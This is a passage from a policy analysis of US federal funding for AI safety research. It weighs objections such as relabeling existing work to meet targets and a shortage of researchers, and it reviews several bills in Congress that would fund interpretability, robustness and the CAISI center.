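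Funders can respond by favoring projects that improve safety more than capability, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends. The objection is stronger for methods that help systems follow instructions than for work such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because a better test doesn't in itself make the model more useful.

### Relabeling to reach a target

A target share would give agencies an incentive to reclassify existing research. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, NSF's computing directorate may already meet a 10 percent target under the broad definition but not under the middle one. An agency in that position could reach the target by choosing the broad definition.

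*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which the first risk analyses set accepted limits on risk during the Cold War. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, so a program can be called safety research without evidence that it helps any system meet a particular limit.

Relabeling would be harder if the government funded named programs with strict rules, as NSF did for safe learning, than if it set a government-wide percentage. Publishing a list of the funded projects would also make relabeling harder, because outsiders could check how agencies classified them. Applicants could still exaggerate their safety aims under either measure.

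### Whether there are enough researchers

A large increase could also exceed what the field can use. Grants in NSF's first safe-learning round averaged about $1 million. At that size, $2 billion would pay for 2,000 new grants a year, about twice as many as the Federation's broad AI search found in NSF's computing directorate each year, and many of those weren't about AI.

Kraprayoon treats the shortage of researchers as a problem that funding can fix. The proposed $40 million fellowship program would support PhD students and recent PhD graduates. It would also hire other researchers for fixed terms to award small, fast grants. A pilot could cost $5 million to $10 million. But training takes years, so the program would do more to prepare for a later funding increase than to make an immediate one productive.

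Safety papers make up a rising share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences, which suggests that interest in the field is growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a policy fellowship that drew more than 3,700 applicants, but people who want to write AI policy may not be able to do technical research.

The limited number of researchers is a strong objection to spending $2 billion a year immediately, but a much weaker one to Kraprayoon's smaller amounts, especially if some of the money goes to computing power and engineers. Total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027, as Kovac reports, so some scientists in other fields may be looking for work.

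### Bills in Congress

The most direct funding proposal is the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on December 3, 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run two prize competitions, one for interpretability and one for adversarial robustness, so the research fits the middle definition.

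The bill would provide $10 million over five years, according to *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The release describes this as some of the first significant federal funding for basic AI security science. That is an exaggeration, given DARPA's earlier assurance programs and NSF's larger program on safe learning. Prizes also usually pay after a team succeeds, so they may do little to help researchers who can't cover the costs themselves.

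The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee. AIP's legislative tracker, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action after the bill's introduction, and PolicySoup's page still showed it in committee at the start of September 2026.

A much broader House bill, U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would establish CAISI in law and authorize $10 million for it in fiscal 2027. That is about what the center already receives, and half the yearly amount in the bill a House committee has approved. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the broader bill in April 2026, and the House referred it to seven committees.

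Other proposals would support safety research less directly:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would also authorize CAISI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.
- The CREATE AI Act would give researchers shared computing resources and data. Senator Martin Heinrich's office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access* presents these as tools for developing safe and trustworthy AI, but capability researchers could use them too.
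- Senator Brian Schatz proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill that would have told DARPA to start research on interpretability, hidden behavior in models and hardware security. The text in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense* includes no dollar amount.

The American Leadership in AI Act comes closest to requiring a separate report on safety spending. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would have to send Congress a summarized budget for the center each year, within 90 days of the President's budget request. The bill would also let CAISI coordinate federal research on the reliability, security and safety of AI, but the budget report would cover only the center, not DARPA's programs or NSF's grants. NIST also wouldn't have to separate CAISI's spending on research from its spending on testing and administration.

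Schatz's amendment would have required a report on DARPA's findings, not its spending. The official summary of the Reliable AI Research Act mentions the competitions but no spending report. To get a government-wide figure, Congress would need a different provision, perhaps modeled on the one that makes agencies report their spending on the National AI Research Institutes separately. Congress would also have to define safety research, or each agency could use its own definition.
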